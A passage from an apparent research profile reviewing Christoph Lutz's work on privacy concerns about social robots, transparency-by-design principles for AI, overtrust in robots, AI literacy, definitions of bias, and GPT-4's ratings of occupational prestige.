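That conclusion is only partly convincing. The questions about "benefits" asked how comfortable respondents would feel with a robot doing chores, helping children with homework or keeping older people company. Someone who is comfortable with this will naturally also say they would like such a robot at home. The answers on benefits and intention shared 61 percent of their variation, slightly too much to pass the usual test of whether two measures are distinct.

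The survey also had a scale for overall concern, which shared 24 percent of its variation with intention before controlling for other factors. Uneasy people wanted robots less, but they also saw fewer benefits, and the link between unease and intention disappeared once the model held benefits constant. If unease makes the benefits look smaller, holding them constant hides part of its effect. However, only one of the scale's four questions mentioned privacy, and the others were about feeling unsafe or finding the robot risky. The case for a paradox is much stronger for the specific worries. Concern about what institutions do with data was high, but it shared just 2 percent of its variation with intention.

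In *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021) gave all participants the same introduction to MIMO, an affordable companion robot. One group then read that MIMO had a privacy certificate, complied with American and European law and stored data securely on the device. The other group read that it had no certificate, broke privacy law, was on by default, ran extra analyses of the user's voice and had weaker security.

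Average overall concern was higher for the riskier version (3.67) than for the safer one (2.31). In *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, the riskier version lowered the intention to use MIMO by 0.65 points, after controlling for trust, social influence, general opinion of robots and demographics. The standardised effect was −0.25, about as large as that of trust (0.22) and roughly half that of social influence (0.47). The full effect may be larger, because respondents rated their trust after reading about the robot. The riskier version probably lowered intention partly by reducing trust, which the analysis held constant.

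The studies' designs explain much of the difference in their results. The survey tested whether people who worry more about privacy want robots less, while the experiment tested whether people want a robot less when it is worse for privacy. People who worry a lot about privacy may want robots as much as anyone else and still refuse one that protects it poorly.

The experiment has the stronger design for showing cause and effect, but it shows only the effect of the robot's description as a whole. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux interpret the result as an effect of privacy concerns, yet their analysis compared versions of the robot and did not use respondents' measured worry. A product that broke the law or seemed badly made may have put some respondents off for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the description also emphasised privacy, and shoppers seldom get such a clear account.

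Neither study tested the paradox in its original sense, because both measured intentions rather than behaviour, and participants did not have to buy a robot or live with one. The authors justify this by citing a meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues of 166 studies with more than 75,000 participants, which found that concerns were related to intentions about as strongly as to behaviour, except for sharing information, where the link with intentions was stronger. This exception is important for social robots because their owners may talk to them every day.

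### What gets people to act

Far more people own smart speakers than social robots. The speakers have microphones but cannot move around the home. Lutz and Newlands surveyed people in the UK about them in 2021. Wang and colleagues report that its respondents were more likely to switch the speaker off during private conversations or delete its recordings if they had more social or institutional concerns. Those with more social concerns were also more careful about what they said near it. These steps are specific and fairly easy, which may be why people's behaviour matched their concerns. The behaviour is self-reported, though, and having to watch one's words at home is a burden as well as a form of protection.

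Clearer information may also help. A team that included Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux built a browser extension that automatically rates a website's privacy and shows the result as a label, and tested it on 825 people in *Visual Privacy* (2026). The labels changed how risky and how beneficial people thought a website was, which indirectly affected their protective behaviour. This fits the privacy calculus, in that people who get usable information do seem to weigh it. According to BI Norwegian Business School, 79 percent of participants remembered the rating and more than 75 percent wanted labels to be mandatory. However, an indirect effect does not mean that behaviour changed much overall, and people probably pay more attention to a label in an experiment than in everyday browsing.

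Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) ran a field experiment with a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie requests on real websites. Even when the design did not push them, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Of the manipulative designs, hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while purely visual tricks had less effect. People deterred by one extra click are unlikely to have weighed the risks carefully. Companies choose to add that click, and regulators could ban it without changing anyone's attitude to privacy.

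## Views on AI: transparency, trust, bias and diversity

When Lutz received the Award for Diversity in AI in June 2026, he said that an AI system can reproduce or amplify existing inequalities if the data, assumptions, design and governance behind it reflect only a narrow set of experiences. He mentioned which social groups are visible in the data, which forms of knowledge count, which harms developers anticipate and whose needs they put first. Collecting more data could help with the first, but the others depend on who makes the decisions. He added that people often discuss AI as a technical or economic development, but "it is also deeply social".

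According to BI Norwegian Business School, the award goes to someone at a Norwegian institution who has been at the forefront of drawing attention to gender issues in AI or to other discrimination, such as by age, sexual orientation or ethnicity. Lutz's published work on AI concerns social harms and governance, and he makes nearly all of his arguments in it with co-authors.

### Nine principles for automated decisions

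Banks, courts and social media companies increasingly let software make or prepare decisions about people. In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and colleagues proposed nine principles for making such systems transparent, writing mainly for engineers.

Felzmann and colleagues modeled their approach to transparency on Privacy by Design, the idea that developers should build privacy in from the start. Privacy by Design began as a set of broad principles in the 1990s, and the European Union later wrote a version of it into its data protection law, the GDPR. The researchers hoped that transparency could also move from broad principles into law.

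| Phase | Principle | What developers and organisations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Proactivity | Plan for transparency from the beginning |
| Design | 2. Integration | Document the whole process, including data gathering and labelling |
| Design | 3. Audience focus | Adapt information to users, regulators or the public |
| Information | 4. Data processing | Explain which data the system uses, how, and where humans step in |
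| Information | 5. Decision standards | Explain the criteria and justify them |
| Information | 6. Risk disclosure | Explain the risks and the measures against them |
| Management | 7. Inspectability | Let outsiders audit the system |
| Management | 8. Responsiveness | Answer questions and complaints properly |
| Management | 9. Reporting | Publish regular figures on use, accuracy and outcomes |

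One of their examples is predictive policing software that uses the number of drug arrests in an area to decide how many police resources to send there. Under principle 4, the police would disclose that the system uses arrest records. Principle 5 is harder to satisfy, because the police would have to justify basing future patrols on past arrests. Felzmann and colleagues borrow three tests from the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt: whether the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, whether the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable.

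Arrest records may well fail the last test. They depend on where the police patrol as well as on where people break the law, so sending more officers to an area can lead to more arrests there, which then seem to justify sending them. Disclosing that the system uses arrest records would not reveal this problem. Under principle 7, an auditor could change the number of arrests in a test case and see how the area's priority changes. Under principle 9, the public would also see figures on where the police use the software, how many decisions it has made and their outcomes.

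### Why disclosure often fails to inform

The main objection to transparency rules is that people can receive information without learning anything useful from it. Most users ignore privacy policies, and those who read them may have no real alternative to the service. Felzmann and colleagues accept this objection and warn that disclosure can shift responsibility onto users who are unable to handle it.

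Content moderation illustrates the difficulty of transparency. Some social media companies publish reports on how many posts they remove and for which violations, but a user whose post has been removed may still not know which rule it broke, whether a person or a program made the decision, or how to follow up on it. Critics have called the reports mostly performative. Felzmann and colleagues suggest giving users individual explanations and giving outsiders much wider access to moderation data.

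Transparency also does not reliably produce trust or accountability. The authors cite experiments in South Korea and the Netherlands in which government transparency had mixed and partly negative effects on trust. Wikipedia records every edit openly, yet someone who adds false information may never be held accountable. Publishing training data can also expose the people in it, and a detailed description of a system can help others to game it.

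In 2026, Xu, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz reviewed 42 publications on "personalised transparency", which means tailoring information to the individual, according to BI Norwegian Business School. They found three core functions: explaining a system, giving users control and adapting what the system discloses. Some tools also recommend choices or make them automatically.

Tailoring disclosures to each user is a good reply to the complaint that they are too long and complicated. Someone who only wants to know whether an app shares her location could get that answer first. Tailoring does much less for a person who cannot avoid the service. It also requires information about the user, which creates a new privacy problem, and a company that decides what each person sees could play down whatever would put that person off.

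Felzmann and colleagues describe their principles as a tool for reflection, without the technical instructions an engineer would need to apply them. They wanted developers and businesses to help refine the principles in practice. They also argue for eventually putting the principles into law, partly because companies may have little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

### Too much trust in machines

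Companies and governments often promote transparency as a way to increase trust in AI, but users can trust a system too much. Lutz was the corresponding author of *Overtrusting robots* (2021), in which Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues developed a research agenda from the RO-MAN workshop on overtrust.

They cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which participants in a realistic emergency tended to follow a robot that had already made mistakes, even when emergency signs pointed elsewhere. In another they cite, by Salem and colleagues, a robot's erratic behaviour made it seem less reliable, yet most participants still carried out its odd requests, including ones that damaged property or leaked information. These experiments show that people may obey a robot they have reason to doubt, but the studies are weaker evidence of trust in the robot itself, since participants may have assumed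 that the researchers would not let anything bad happen.

The agenda covers six topics: a shared definition of overtrust, deception, human likeness, the wider systems around robots, liability and education. Human likeness is the most disputed. Some researchers advise against humanlike robots because people may credit them with abilities or good intentions they lack. Aroyo and colleagues find this too simple. People sometimes overtrust machines because they think machines are objective and never fail, and a robot that seems more human might remind them that it can make mistakes. The best design therefore depends on why people overtrust the robot.

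On liability, they discuss a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to drive itself. Belgian traffic law required drivers to be able to take control at all times, but research they cite suggests that people cannot realistically do so within a second or two. They argue that drivers will get the full benefit of autonomous cars only if the law lets them rely on the car, with an insurer, operator or producer paying for damage. A manufacturer that advertises its cars as safe may also face more liability under European product law, which bases liability on the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

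### Which kinds of trust can regulation change?

In 2023 Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton, Mayer and Lutz used earlier research on trust in automation to examine whether the right rules will make people trust AI, as policymakers often assume. They identified 16 factors that affect trust and asked how far regulation could influence each one.

According to the BI Norwegian Business School analysis, rules about which tasks AI may perform are more likely to influence trust than measures to make people aware of complacency and automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. This somewhat weakens the case for regulators taking on the educational part of the overtrust agenda. However, the framework draws on existing literature, and the team did not test whether a particular law changed anyone's trust.

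The legal scholar Orly Lobel is more ambitious about policy. In *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust* (2023), she argues that policy should aim for the right amount and the right kind of trust in AI. Lutz and his co-authors would probably agree with this goal, since they worry about both too little trust and too much, but they differ from Lobel on how much control regulators have. If trust depends heavily on a user's personality or past experience, a law can change it only slightly.

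Trust may also influence regulation. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, three of the four researchers behind the 16 factors, compared how regulation emerged for AI, aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and self-checkouts. They found that distrust was associated with an issue becoming political, and that it probably helped make AI a political issue in the European Union. A simple comparison of trust before and after a new law could therefore mislead, because the distrust that prompted the law may still affect people's answers.

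With Soto-Sanfiel and Angulo-Brunet, Lutz developed SAIL4ALL, a 56-item AI literacy scale, in 2025 and tested it on three samples in the United Kingdom. The items cover what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it. The scale has a true/false version, which can measure what people know, and a five-point version, which can measure what they think they know. Comparing the two could help to find people who overestimate their understanding, although people who understand AI may still use it carelessly.

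In 2026, Jarrahi, Karami, Lutz and others studied how Twitter/X users humanise ChatGPT. They credited it with emotions, personality and human ways of thinking, and described social interactions with it. The team argues that social media can reinforce such views, with consequences for trust and misinformation. But people who post about ChatGPT are not typical of all its users, and someone who thanks it or calls it moody may be joking.

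In their work on "hybrid intelligence", Lutz, Jarrahi and Newlands take a more positive view of what AI could be for. In a 2026 chapter, they describe systems that combine the strengths of people and AI while keeping human needs and authority central. On this view, AI should support human decisions and creativity instead of replacing them.

### What researchers mean by bias

Lutz's largest study of AI bias, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), examines how researchers study the subject. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, including Lutz, used a computer to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles by topic. They began with 16,464 papers that had "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, removed duplicates and papers from before the 2000s, and then searched for terms related to AI.

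They used a method called Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which treats each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and each article as a mixture of topics. It produced 39 topics. The team ran the analysis three times and kept the 24 topics that appeared each time, then dropped six that were unclear or irrelevant. The remaining 18 include very different meanings of the word:

| Research area | What "bias" means there |
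|---|---|
| Neural networks | A number that training adjusts to improve performance |
| Brain scans | A smooth distortion in MRI images |
| Computer vision | People's tendency to look at the centre of an image, which developers may copy on purpose |
| Search algorithms | A deliberate preference for promising solutions |
| Fairness | Discrimination by attributes such as gender, race or ethnicity |

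In a neural network, a unit's output is typically f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are inputs, the w's are their weights and b is a term called the bias, whose removal would not make the system fairer.

Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that AI researchers lack a common understanding of bias and need a more cohesive one. This result comes partly from how they collected the papers, because a search for the word "bias" finds every meaning of it. Someone correcting a distorted brain scan and someone studying racial discrimination use the same word for different problems, so they aren't disagreeing about what bias is. Still, when a developer reports having "reduced bias", a reader could mistakenly think that the system discriminates less.

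The team also divides the research into technical work, which treats bias as an error or a setting, and sociotechnical work, which looks at unfair outcomes for social groups. They place data problems mostly on the sociotechnical side. This is hard to reconcile with two of the four topics in that group, search algorithms and the training of image-recognition networks, because they say researchers on those topics often pay little attention to social consequences. They acknowledge that the division isn't rigid.

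Their more important claim is that bias is not solely a technical problem. There is still a good case for technical fixes, and the review includes many examples. When a group is rare in the data, developers can duplicate its examples or add artificial ones, which has improved predictions for such groups. They can also correct labels from annotators who favour one answer, build a collection of faces with a better racial balance, or use a tool such as OmniFair to make a model meet a chosen fairness rule. Developers can test and repeat these methods, which is harder to do with a call for wider social change.

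Jarrahi and colleagues accept that such methods help but argue that they cannot address the social setting. A company that has long promoted men over equally good women could have complete and accurate records, and a model trained on them would still learn to prefer men. A fairness rule might correct this, but someone has to decide which rule is fair, and OmniFair leaves that choice to its user. The technical and social approaches therefore complement each other.

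Ghosh and Wilson's (2025) review of ten years of research from four leading venues, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, found that ideas of bias were too narrow and centred on gender, whereas Jarrahi and colleagues had found too many meanings. The results are compatible because Ghosh and Wilson reviewed work on biased outputs, while Jarrahi and colleagues included almost any AI research that used the word "bias". Ghosh and Wilson's finding is closer to Lutz's point about which harms developers anticipate, since researchers who look mainly for gender bias may miss other kinds.

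### How GPT-4 rated occupations

In *A technological construction of society* (2025), Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands looked for bias in GPT-4's answers. They had the model rate the prestige and social value of 580 occupations and compared its scores with those from the British survey of occupations. The two sets of scores were highly correlated in every major occupational group.

A high correlation means that GPT-4 put occupations in roughly the same order as people did, not that it gave them the same scores. A model that rated every job 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the survey. According to the abstract of *A technological construction of society*, GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did and badly misjudged many digital, stigmatised and illicit occupations.

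*Digital avatars for different professions* (Lutz, 2024) reports that GPT-4 rated the social value of email marketers and online video creators at about 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, while people rated it at about 28. The gap was also above 30 points for marketing managers and people who train chatbots. A researcher who had used GPT-4 instead of the survey might therefore have missed much of the British public's low regard for digital occupations.

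GPT-4's scores were also closer to those of white and female respondents than to those of black and male respondents. Lutz takes this as a sign of bias, but sample size could also explain the racial difference. Black respondents would be a small minority in a typical British sample, and averages from fewer people are less precise, so their average scores would match GPT-4's less closely even without bias. Sample size is unlikely to explain the gender difference, because samples usually include similar numbers of women and men.

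Lutz concluded that such models could be cheap and useful research tools if researchers account for the models' errors. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, and their errors may be smaller or affect different occupations. His DISTINCT project will study how generative AI judges the status of individual people.
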